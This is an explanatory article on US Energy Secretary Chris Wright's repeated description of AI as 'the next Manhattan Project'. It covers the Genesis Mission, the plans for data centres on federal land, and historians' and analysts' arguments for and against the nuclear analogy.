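# Energy Secretary Chris Wright's description of AI as "the next Manhattan Project"

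## What Chris Wright said in 2025 and the wartime project he invoked

Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, began calling artificial intelligence (AI) "the next Manhattan Project" in February 2025, three weeks after taking office. The Manhattan Project was the secret US government programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Wright meant that the United States was in another race for a technology that would determine its place in the world, this time against China, and must not come second. He repeated the comparison through the year at press conferences, in official releases and on social media. In November 2025 he used a version of it to launch the Genesis Mission, a federal programme led by his department to speed up science with AI.

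Wright made the comparison most fully on 24 February, outside the house in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lived while he directed the design of the bomb. "AI is the next Manhattan Project," Wright told reporters. *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*, Kirsten Laskey's story for the Los Alamos Daily Post, quotes him as adding that it would be "equally harrowing if we end up second and behind in AI" and that the country had to win "the second Manhattan Project race" as it had won the first.

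### The secretary, his department and its laboratories

Wright is an engineer who made his career in oil and gas. He studied at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and in 1992 founded Pinnacle Technologies, which mapped the cracks drillers open in rock to release oil and gas. He later ran Liberty Energy, a fracking company. President Trump nominated him as energy secretary in November 2024, and the Senate confirmed him on 3 February 2025. The vote was 59 to 38, according to *USA Energy Sec Says We're at the Start of a New Manhattan Project*, a story on the oil-industry news site Rigzone. He still held the post in September 2026, the date of Heatmap's podcast interview *Energy Secretary Chris Wright on Why Wind Isn’t Part of an ‘Energy Dominance’ Agenda*.

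Besides handling energy policy, the Energy Department (DOE) looks after the country's nuclear weapons, develops reactors for Navy submarines and aircraft carriers, and cleans up the land where earlier generations made bomb material. It owns 17 national laboratories, most of them run by contractors. Some exist chiefly for weapons work. In a newspaper article, *New Mexico’s National Labs Will Play an Essential Role in Unleashing American Energy*, Wright (2025) described Los Alamos as the only place in the country able to design and manufacture plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. Sandia, in Albuquerque, checks the safety and reliability of every type of weapon each year. Other laboratories do mostly open science. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, houses Frontier, which in 2022 became the first supercomputer to pass a quintillion calculations a second. Machines of that class are one reason an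 energy secretary speaks about AI.

The department has a better claim than most to the Manhattan Project's name. In its official history, which Rigzone quotes, the department calls itself the "direct descendent" of the Manhattan Engineer District, which the Army Corps of Engineers set up to build the bomb. The department still owns land at most of the major wartime sites. The former deputy energy secretary Daniel Poneman (2024) recounts in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the Atomic Energy Commission succeeded the wartime project, the Energy Research and Development Administration replaced the commission in 1974, and the new Department of Energy took charge of the nuclear deterrent in 1977.

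The Manhattan Project began because American officials feared that Nazi Germany would be the first to build an atomic bomb. Otto Hahn had split the uranium atom in Berlin in 1938. General Leslie Groves commanded the project for the Army, and Oppenheimer led the scientific side. Most of the work was done at three sites: workers at Oak Ridge enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos designed and assembled the bombs. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had cost $2.2 billion by the end of the war, not adjusted for inflation. In August 1945 the United States dropped two of the bombs on Japan.

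### February 2025

On 5 February, two days after his confirmation, Wright told staff at the Department of Energy's headquarters in Washington the story of the Manhattan Project at some length, from Hahn's experiment to the summer of 1945. He did not yet compare AI to it. In the department's transcript, *Secretary Chris Wright Delivers Welcome Remarks to DOE Staff* (2025), he discussed AI separately, as a field whose basic science came partly from the laboratories, as a technology that would work alongside quantum computing, and as one reason the country would need more electricity. He also read out nine goals for the department, which did not include AI.

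In the same speech, Wright complained that Americans had made it too hard to build things. He said most of the building to come "is not going to be done by the government" but by businesses and risk-takers, with the department as their technology partner and sometimes their regulator.

Nineteen days later he was in Los Alamos, the first stop on a tour of all 17 laboratories. "This is where it all began," he said, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *U.S. Energy Secretary Wright makes first visit to Los Alamos National Lab* (2025). He toured the plutonium facility and the supercomputing centre, and over a working lunch he said the task was "to keep the Lab moving as fast as possible". At the Oppenheimer house, he told the press that the Manhattan Project had come together in two and a half years. He called it a "moonshot" to get the weapon before America's enemies did, and credited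 it with ending the war, saving tens of thousands of American lives and setting the country up to win the Cold War.

The next day, 25 February, he met reporters in Albuquerque at the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History. Hannah Grover (2025), writing for NM Political Report, quoted him as seeing "a second Manhattan Project coming" and as saying it was critical that the United States "wins this war, wins this competition". According to an Associated Press story in The Durango Herald, he said that to win, the country needed reliable and affordable electricity and the infrastructure to move it. He also told reporters, in Grover's paraphrase, that the first investigations into AI began at Sandia National Laboratories, though most accounts of the field start with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956.

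Two texts under his name came out around the same visit. In his official statement, the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025), he recalled the Manhattan Project and said the nation was again calling on its "brilliant minds" to "win the next race: AI". His article in the Albuquerque Journal tells the same wartime story, with Groves, Oppenheimer and the fear of a German bomb, and closes with nearly the same call to the nation's "brightest minds". But the article never mentions AI, and its stated mission is cheaper energy, a stronger grid and more American manufacturing. Wright evidently liked telling the wartime story for its own sake, and in the last week of February he was still trying out which goal to attach it to. He was also careless with the history. In the official statement he credits both New Mexico laboratories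 with a part in the Manhattan Project, but in the article he dates Sandia's emergence from Los Alamos to 1949.

Wright named China as the rival when he visited Oak Ridge on 28 February 2025. He had come for an event where more than a thousand laboratory scientists tried out AI models, and he shared the platform with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said at a news conference, which the Knoxville public radio station WUOT covered in *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2* (2025). He said China had "huge resources" and was "massively focused on artificial intelligence", and warned that "we will lose Manhattan Project 2" unless the United States let loose its entrepreneurs and builders. The government's job, he said, was to "help enable the industry to run fast and hard". Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary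 focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* also quoted his remark that AI was "hitting critical mass", a term from the physics of the bomb.

The written version was tidier and made energy the first step toward winning the global AI race, where before it had been a condition of winning. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), Wright promised that the United States would win the race, "but first, we must unleash our energy dominance".

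### From data centres to the Genesis Mission

From April onward Wright used the phrase mostly to promote data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI, and the power plants to supply them. On 3 April the Department of Energy listed 16 of its own sites where private firms might build both, and it aimed to have them operating by the end of 2027. "The global race for AI dominance is the next Manhattan project," Wright said in the announcement, *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). He said President Trump's leadership and "the innovation of our National Labs" would bring victory.

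Wright was more businesslike when he spoke to reporters in Colorado that day. He said private companies would put up the capital and might pay rent for the land, and the host laboratory might receive "some allocation of computing power" in return (Marshall and Plautz, 2025, *Chris Wright elaborates on DOE data center build-out, job cuts*). He called it "a commercial arrangement".

Wright repeated the slogan on 20 May in a video on X, saying, "This is Manhattan Project 2." A "meaningful lead" for China, he said, would make for "a different world in the future". The partisan left-wing site Daily Kos quoted the slogan in *Energy secretary ominously brags that AI is Manhattan Project 2*. It objected that he was celebrating a programme whose bombs killed tens of thousands of Japanese civilians, deaths his speeches leave out. Wright says almost the same words about China in footage shot at Oak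 Ridge for *Manhattan Project 2.0*, from the right-wing outlet The Daily Wire.

By summer he was using the comparison for routine business. In a release about new leadership for the office that protects energy infrastructure, reposted as OrangeSlices AI's *DOE Announces New Leadership to Tackle Challenges of Growing Energy Demand*, he called the race for AI leadership "the new Manhattan Project" and said that winning it depended on abundant, affordable energy. On 15 July he posted on X, "The AI race is the second Manhattan project". The same day, according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* (2025), Trump was in Pennsylvania announcing $92 billion of private investment in data centres and energy. Nine days later the department narrowed its list of federal sites to four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In the Department of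 Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), Wright called the choice a bold step "to accelerate the next Manhattan Project".

Wright's statements differ on what the new project is. At Los Alamos it was AI itself, in Albuquerque the "very fast moving pace of AI", in April the race for dominance, and in late July something that the use of federal land would speed up. Groves had one goal, a working bomb, and would know when he had achieved it, but Wright never named an equivalent.

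Wright's wording changed with the launch of the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. "Throughout history, from the Manhattan Project to the Apollo mission," he said in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the nation's "brightest minds and industries" had answered the call. He still invoked the laboratories' heritage and the aim of American leadership in AI, but he now paired the Manhattan Project with Apollo, a civilian programme carried out in public. This was perhaps a smaller change than it looks, since he had called the bomb a moonshot in February. His quoted statement does not mention China. The mission's aim also differed from that of the wartime project. It was to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, a much slower pace than a dash of two and a half years.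 Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, kept the pairing in December, when he described it in a Department of Energy (2025) document as a "Manhattan or Apollo-scale" project.

That same month Wright told TIME magazine that AI was the administration's "No. 1 scientific priority" (Alexander Hall, *Trump administration's top 'scientific priority is AI,' energy secretary says*, Fox News, 2025). He expected AI to help make fusion power work, and fusion to supply electricity for AI. He had long been interested in fusion, and told his staff in that first speech that he had gone to MIT at 17 because it had two experimental fusion machines.

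The Manhattan comparison is missing from the published remarks of Wright's on two occasions in 2026, but these are too few to show that he had dropped it. His statement of 22 July on the first 278 Genesis projects, in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), talked about bold ideas and the strength of the proposals. The remarks quoted in NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, a summary of a session he gave at a technology fair that year, focus on electricity, fusion and the power grid. Others were still using the comparison in April, when the Office of Rep. Wittman's *Letter to Secretary Wright in Support of the Genesis Mission* (2026) assured him that the programme "goes well beyond the Manhattan Project and Apollo missions".

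### The part he gave the laboratories

Wright said at Los Alamos that it and its sister laboratories would "need to work at high speed and be enabled to win that race". He did not say who would enable them or what winning would require of a laboratory. He also did not say in any of these statements that the laboratories would build the leading AI models, although listeners at Los Alamos could easily have taken him to mean that the laboratory would do for AI what it had done for the bomb. Private companies were building those models then and still are.

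Wright gave the laboratories supporting jobs. Their scientists tested the companies' models on research problems at Oak Ridge. Under the April plan, some laboratories would host the companies' data centres and perhaps get computing time in exchange. In November he promised to unleash their "supercomputers, and data resources", and the department counted on about 40,000 of its scientists, engineers and technical staff to help build the Genesis platform. When a reporter at Los Alamos asked whether that spring's federal layoffs would reach the laboratories, he answered that contractors managed them and that he foresaw "likely zero impact".

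The Department of Energy's own AI office has described a more ambitious plan. On its web page, *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, it set itself the task of founding a "Scientific Superintelligence (SSI) Lab". The lab would use data from across the national laboratories to build foundation models (large AI models that users can adapt to many tasks). It would work with universities and companies to make these models into tools for particular scientific problems.

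The name implies more than that, because "superintelligence" usually means AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The Department of Energy uses the word far more broadly. Another of its web pages, *What is Super Intelligence?*, applies it to "machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which is roughly what most people call AI.

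## What a Manhattan Project for AI can mean

People who ask for a Manhattan Project for AI want quite different things, and they seldom say which. Some want private firms to build AI as fast as they can, with the government supplying energy, building sites and help from its laboratories. Some want the government to lead or fund a crash programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence before any other country. AGI usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Others want a public science programme in which government laboratories use AI as a tool to solve problems in physics, medicine or energy.

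Even careful writers conflate these meanings. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out over dozens of others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. She cites Wright and a congressional advisory commission one after the other as examples of the Manhattan version. But the commission wanted Congress to fund a race to AGI, while Wright wanted companies to run the race and the government to remove obstacles.

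### The crash programme

The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security, and all 12 members approved the report in November 2024. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, along with money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the defense secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other work.

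This recommendation borrows General Groves's priority over everyone else more than his organisation, since it names no commander and no laboratory. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that it had no specific funding plan, and that one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, suggested lighter regulation of data centres, which someone who wanted only urgency could also have proposed. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist who covers AI and geopolitics complained of "threadbare evidence" for starting such a race. Two commissioners were still discussing the plan with Axios (2025) on 4 February, the day after the Senate confirmed Wright.

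The target is also unclear. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, and adds that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher, since a system could match ordinary people at everything without surpassing the best of them. A system that met the higher standard would be closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

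The idea is older than the commission's report. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a state project to build superintelligence. The idea reached the mainstream in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long online essay called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

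Aschenbrenner expected it to happen the way the American response to Covid did in March 2020, when officials played down the danger until it was close, and then Congress spent trillions within weeks. AI would begin to automate software engineering and other office work. A system would do something frightening, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and officials might discover that China had infiltrated the leading AI companies. Around 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

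Aschenbrenner thought the project could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government, and need not involve literal nationalisation. His main reason for wanting government involvement was the risk of theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them has a copy of the model. He doubted that any private company could protect them from a determined Chinese effort. He also thought it absurd for a chief executive to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and he expected competing start-ups to race through the most dangerous period, when a single project with a clear lead could slow down.

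Aschenbrenner said he was predicting all this, not recommending it. But he also wrote that no other option was sane and that an early start would be better, so the chapter is also advocacy. The dates he gave are only now arriving, and the takeover had not happened by December 2026.

One can agree with Aschenbrenner that AI will advance quickly and that armies will depend on it without expecting a government takeover. Armies also depend on electricity, which is needed to manufacture every tank and missile, yet no government developed it in a secret crash programme, and private firms did much of the inventing and building. Steel, explosives and computing have similar histories. A government that wants a secret bomber guards the blueprints and the last stages of production, but buys most of the inputs from an open industrial base. The atomic bomb was the exception, because the state oversaw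 nearly the whole production chain. Aschenbrenner's own example of the B-29 bomber tends to support this objection, since Boeing built it in partnership with the military and it cost more than the Manhattan Project.

The disagreement depends on how much work is left once a company has trained a model. If users must still combine it with their own data, tools and secrets before it does anything of military value, the government can guard those and leave the model on sale, as one input to thousands of products. But if a model can plan a cyberattack or design a weapon more or less unaided, a thief with the weights has nearly everything he needs, and Aschenbrenner's case looks much stronger. His case gets stronger with each generation of models that needs less help. A government takeover is therefore not inevitable, but nobody can rule it out.

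### The features of the wartime project

The wartime project had one product, and its first test, in July 1945, showed everyone involved that it worked. Companies such as DuPont and Chrysler did much of the work, but a commentary in the South China Morning Post stresses that the federal government remained the owner. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a think-tank commentary, credits the Army's engineers, military police and counterintelligence units with building the secret cities and securing the plants. The table compares these features with each thing a speaker might mean today by a Manhattan Project for AI.

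| Feature of the wartime project | Urgency | Crash programme | Public science programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defined end product | No: many rival products | Partly: AGI, with no agreed test | No: findings in many fields |
| State ownership | No: companies own the models | Partly: contracts or a joint venture | Partly: public laboratories, private partners |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets only | Yes for Aschenbrenner; the commission does not specify | Not for most research |
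| Unified command | No | Yes for Aschenbrenner; the commission names no leader | Possible, if one department leads |
| Guaranteed budget | No: private capital | The commission wants multiyear contracts but names no sum | No: Congress decides as it goes |
| A point at which the work is finished | No | Only if someone settles what counts as AGI | No: at most a target date |

Only the crash programme closely resembles the original Manhattan Project, and even that resemblance depends on details its supporters have left open. Urgency alone doesn't match the original on any row of the table. That doesn't make it a bad policy, but the comparison offers little to support it beyond a mood.

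Private firms have reached the Manhattan Project's scale of funding without a wartime government. At its peak the project cost 0.4 per cent of US GDP, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out that investors had committed roughly that much a year to Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI and its partners. However, investors are more likely than a government at war to change their minds.

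Wright's own words mostly suggest that he uses the comparison to convey urgency. FedScoop's *Energy secretary* reports his view that government should "get out of the way" of the AI race. The Nashville public radio station WPLN reported that, in practice, his announcement of "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge meant his department would promote nuclear energy there, mainly to power AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory described the visit as a declaration of urgency.

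Some of Wright's other statements could describe a crash programme. He spoke to Laskey and other reporters in Los Alamos as if the laboratories were the ones competing. In its official statement after that visit, the Department of Energy quoted him as promising to use the nation's "unparalleled research and development infrastructure" to win a "great power competition". He also applied the name "Manhattan Project" to the pace of AI, which nobody can fund or command. By November 2025 he had applied it to a third idea, the public science programme called the Genesis Mission.

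Critics noted that the two projects differ in ownership. The South China Morning Post commentary says Washington was once the sovereign owner but is "a mere tenant" under the Genesis Mission. The legal-affairs outlet CAFE contrasts the bomb, which the government owned and built to win a declared war, with a platform built with private partners on commercial terms that are not yet settled.

### Objections from history

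Calls for a crash programme were already common in 2019. Around then, the historian of science Joseph D. Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina replied in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, which begins with the state of the science. By 1942 physicists had about half a century of atomic and nuclear research to draw on, including the principles of fission, and the remaining work was mostly engineering. Nobody understands intelligence that well, so a crash programme to build it would be a riskier bet.

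The bomb was also a narrow problem. Enough of the right kind of atom, packed into a small enough space, will explode. Separating uranium-235 and getting plutonium to detonate properly were very hard, but the people doing that work knew its purpose. AI researchers, by contrast, do not agree on how they would recognise AGI.

The remaining differences are in circumstances. Scientists fleeing Central Europe in the 1930s had given the United States a rare concentration of talent, and the war allowed the government to set nearly all of it to one task. AI researchers, by contrast, work for firms with different aims. The Manhattan Project's funding was also unprecedented, equal to about $30 billion when Martin and Halina wrote. Fear of Hitler focused the project's scientists in a way that no worry about AI did in 2019.

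Some of these points have held up better than others. Martin and Halina thought AI might attract as much money as the Manhattan Project, worldwide and over several decades, and Stargate alone has exceeded that. AI companies have made their models far more capable without first having a theory of intelligence, which weakens the objection about missing principles. The lack of an agreed endpoint is as much a problem as ever, as the commission's definition of AGI shows, and the experts still work for rivals.

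The only likeness Martin and Halina accept is that the scientists who built the bomb had almost no say in what happened to it. In the Franck Report, a group of physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon and foresaw the arms race that followed, but the government used it on two cities. Martin and Halina expect the makers of AI to have as little influence over its use. For most other purposes, they prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid, which began with private firms and spread piecemeal amid disputes over who should control it. Governments had to regulate the grid before it could work on a large scale.

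In an October 2026 column for the Financial Times, the economic historian Adam Tooze contrasted the Manhattan Project with the private origins of AI. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published the column in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new 'Manhattan Project'"). Tooze regards the wartime project as a model of state industrial policy that opened an age of government-funded science, which the Trump administration now opposes. In his account, AI grew out of Silicon Valley's search engines and advertising algorithms. Companies first funded it from their own large cash reserves and later with money from Wall Street, and Tooze describes the people in charge as businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest.

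Tooze also thinks the comparison lets people feel better about the present than they should. It calls to mind scientists wrestling with their consciences and a war that the right side won. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) writes, "We speak of the Manhattan project, less of Hiroshima, Nagasaki." He also repeats a colleague's remark that stopping the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. The remark implies that AI would be much harder to stop because so much private money is invested in it.

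He is right about where AI came from, but he overstates the contrast with nuclear weapons. By his own account, the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1990s dollars) on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed. Profit was a motive in the nuclear age too, but it came after the bomb, whereas in AI it was present from the start.

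### The case for nuclear history all the same

Scholars still look to nuclear history for guidance on AI, and some of the lessons they draw are useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use this history to derive lessons for governing AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers, then followed up their references. Her main finding is that the comparison can be worth making even where the two technologies differ.

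Nuclear strategists left behind a precise vocabulary for deterrence, stability and arms control, which analysts can use to say exactly how rivalry over AI differs. Old proposals also make bold new ones easier to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to accept international control of atomic energy, and an American plan of 1946 would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Above all, analysts can learn from the history's many failures. In one of the works Hatz reviewed, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concludes that rivals would stay close behind a secret AI project too, and that its leaders would have little time for safety work at the end. This counts against Aschenbrenner's hope that a state project would secure a long enough lead to use some of it for safety work.

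Hatz acknowledges several weaknesses in the analogy. Software is easier to copy and harder to monitor than warheads and uranium, which inspectors can count and measure. Private firms dominate AI, while states controlled nuclear technology early on. AI also changes faster, and no event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb. Because there was only one nuclear age, nobody can test which of its decisions mattered. Her favourable verdict also partly reflects her choice of works. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, which probably removed some of its critics.

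Gibbons finds the comparison most helpful for thinking about who decides. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit that power. The heads of a few AI companies also decide, more or less alone, when to release models that other people might use to attack power grids or make biological weapons. Unlike a president, who knows what the missiles will do, these companies learn what people do with a model only after releasing it.

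## What the Energy Department and AI companies have done together

AI companies were working with the national laboratories before Wright took office. In 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos began studying how scientists could safely use its models in biological research. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to use. Los Alamos owned the machine and chose the research, and OpenAI kept ownership of the model.

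Wright announced "Manhattan Project 2" at the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session" on 28 February 2025, which OpenAI hosted with nine laboratories, including Los Alamos, Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne. The scientists were there to test existing models, not to build new ones. According to the Department of Energy, they tried leading models on their own research, judged the answers and helped to "improve future AI systems". OpenAI got expert criticism that would have been expensive to hire, and the scientists learned what the models could do for them.

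*How Chris Wright is remaking the national labs* (Dabbs and Marshall, 2025) describes a deal for Amazon's cloud business to develop an AI troubleshooting system for the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant fusion laser.

The agreements became broader under the Genesis Mission. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed memoranda of understanding with the department. Such memoranda state an intention to cooperate and normally don't require anyone to spend money. A separate Genesis Mission Consortium grew from about 40 members in July 2026 to about 70 by November, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). By then industry had committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens (the units of text companies use to measure usage) and other help. In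 July, a headline listed on the department's page *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) had put its partners' commitments at just over $800 million, though the two totals may not cover the same partners. Much of this help is in kind, so its dollar value depends on the prices companies set for their own products.

Early in 2026 Anthropic, one of the signatories, refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. President Trump then told every federal agency, formally including the Energy Department, to stop using the company's products. A federal judge in California suspended the instruction in March. The effect on the laboratories' daily work is uncertain. In July the department promised research teams "advanced AI models" from industry partners but did not name the companies.

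### Supercomputers

The department has traditionally bought its supercomputers and decided who may use them. Doudna, the machine Wright announced at the Berkeley laboratory in May 2025, follows that pattern. Dell is building it with Nvidia chips, and it should have more than ten times the computing power of the laboratory's existing machine.

In October 2025 the department tried another arrangement. The chip maker AMD and its partners would put two machines, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge under a $1 billion partnership. Nvidia and Oracle would put two more at Argonne, near Chicago, one of them with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Reuters reported that at Oak Ridge the companies would supply the machines and the capital, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. This arrangement gets the laboratories large machines sooner, but they no longer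 decide alone what runs on them.

### Data centres on federal land

The department mostly acts as a landlord for data centres. Wright said in June 2025 that the department wanted agreements with developers partly to "bring some money in". He also promised data centres "on national lab property". Dabbs and Marshall report that most of the computing power would go to the large cloud companies. By late 2026, the two projects furthest along were at former uranium enrichment plants, Portsmouth in Ohio and Paducah in Kentucky.

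| Site | Who builds and owns | Planned size | Latest position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, a SoftBank company | 10 gigawatts | OpenAI to lease about 8 gigawatts; first part due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield develops and operates the campus; NextEra owns the power plant | 1.8 gigawatts | Partners chosen; completion due in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, if lease talks succeed | 1 gigawatt | Negotiations announced in July |
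| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | No developer | Not settled | Department turned down all proposals, for now |

Portsmouth is the largest project, although it was not on the Department of Energy's shortlist of four sites in July 2025. The department announced it with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio in March 2026 (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*, 2026). According to Forster's *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (2026), SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres, and OpenAI will rent them for 20 years. Nvidia, whose hardware will fill them, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support.

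Much of the campus may not stand on federal land. SB Energy's permit applications covered a little over 1,000 acres of private land near the old plant, and Forster could not establish whether OpenAI's first buildings would go on the government's site. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that by late October newer filings showed the project spreading further across the surrounding land. If the first buildings go up on private land, the government will seem to have contributed more by introducing the partners than by providing a site.

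Private investors are to invest more than $100 billion at Paducah, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement. The Associated Press's *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) puts the department's estimate for cleaning up the site at about $17 billion, with work ending in 2065. The Savannah River project is less advanced. The department's nuclear weapons agency has chosen Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease there for a data centre that would run first on natural gas and later on nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

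In October 2025, the department offered companies two tracts at Oak Ridge. One included 83 acres of the Manhattan Project National Historical Park, where the K-25 plant had enriched uranium for atomic bombs. A department official spoke of "Manhattan Project 2.0". *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the department was turning down the proposals it had asked for so that it could finish the leases in Ohio and Kentucky. A spokesman said the department had not ruled out data centres at Oak Ridge later.

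The department wanted data centres running on its land by the end of 2027. Even if they stay on schedule, the Portsmouth and Paducah projects will both miss that date.

### The Genesis Mission order

The laboratories have a larger role in the Genesis Mission. President Trump created it with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The energy secretary carries out the mission within his department, while the president's science adviser leads it overall and coordinates the other agencies, so it has no single commander like General Groves.

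Its main component is the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data and AI models. Researchers would use federal data to train foundation models for particular sciences. They would then build AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to propose hypotheses, run simulations and direct robotic laboratories.

The order gave Wright 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 90 days to identify the computers available. He had 120 days to choose the first data and models and plan how to bring in more, and 240 days to review the country's robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, he was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. The department published 26 challenges on 12 February, according to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for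 Genesis Mission* (Clare Zhang, 2026). It unveiled the platform during the mission's first year, and in July it was promising access to the teams it had selected for awards.

The order directs Wright to establish "clear policies" on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, including for inventions that come out of experiments directed by AI. But it doesn't settle whether a new alloy, for example, would belong to the laboratory that made it, the company whose model suggested it or the university whose data trained the model. Ownership may be the most important term for a company deciding what to contribute.

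The phrase "subject to available appropriations" recurs throughout the order, including in the 270-day deadline. Under the Constitution, only Congress can release federal money, so a president can order a department to build a platform but can't fund it that way. The head of the Genesis Mission has to request money every year, while Groves had a wartime budget that Congress approved with few questions.

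The best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, but it comes from the department's announcement and is not in the order. Meeting it would require growth of about 7 per cent a year, and the department has not said how it would measure that. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told a House committee in December 2025 that he would judge success by computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models and whether scientists adopted them (Clare Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). These mostly measure what goes into research, so the laboratories could do well on all of them without making discoveries any faster.

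### Awards so far

The first awards, in December 2025, totaled $320 million and went mostly to the laboratories. Argonne received $30 million for a consortium to build self-improving scientific models. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will distribute models and data to other researchers.

In March 2026 the department invited laboratories, universities and companies to compete for $293 million. First-phase awards range from $500,000 to $750,000, and second-phase awards from $6 million to $15 million over three years (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The department received more than 5,000 applications. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, Gil called this the largest response in the department's history, about two and a half times the previous record.

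The department selected 278 projects in July, roughly one in 18 applications. Universities lead 168 of them (60 per cent), national laboratories 87 (31 per cent), companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. Companies are more common as partners, and make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, will use AI to speed up nuclear plant construction and cut the plants' running costs. Selection did not guarantee funding, since the department could still withdraw during negotiations.

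In October the Department of Energy added 12 second-phase projects worth $159 million and six first-phase projects, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private firm, will build a detailed simulation of its experimental fusion machine. MIT will apply AI to calculations in particle physics, and Fermilab, a national laboratory near Chicago, will design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold. The same day, the department announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a graduate fellowship, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

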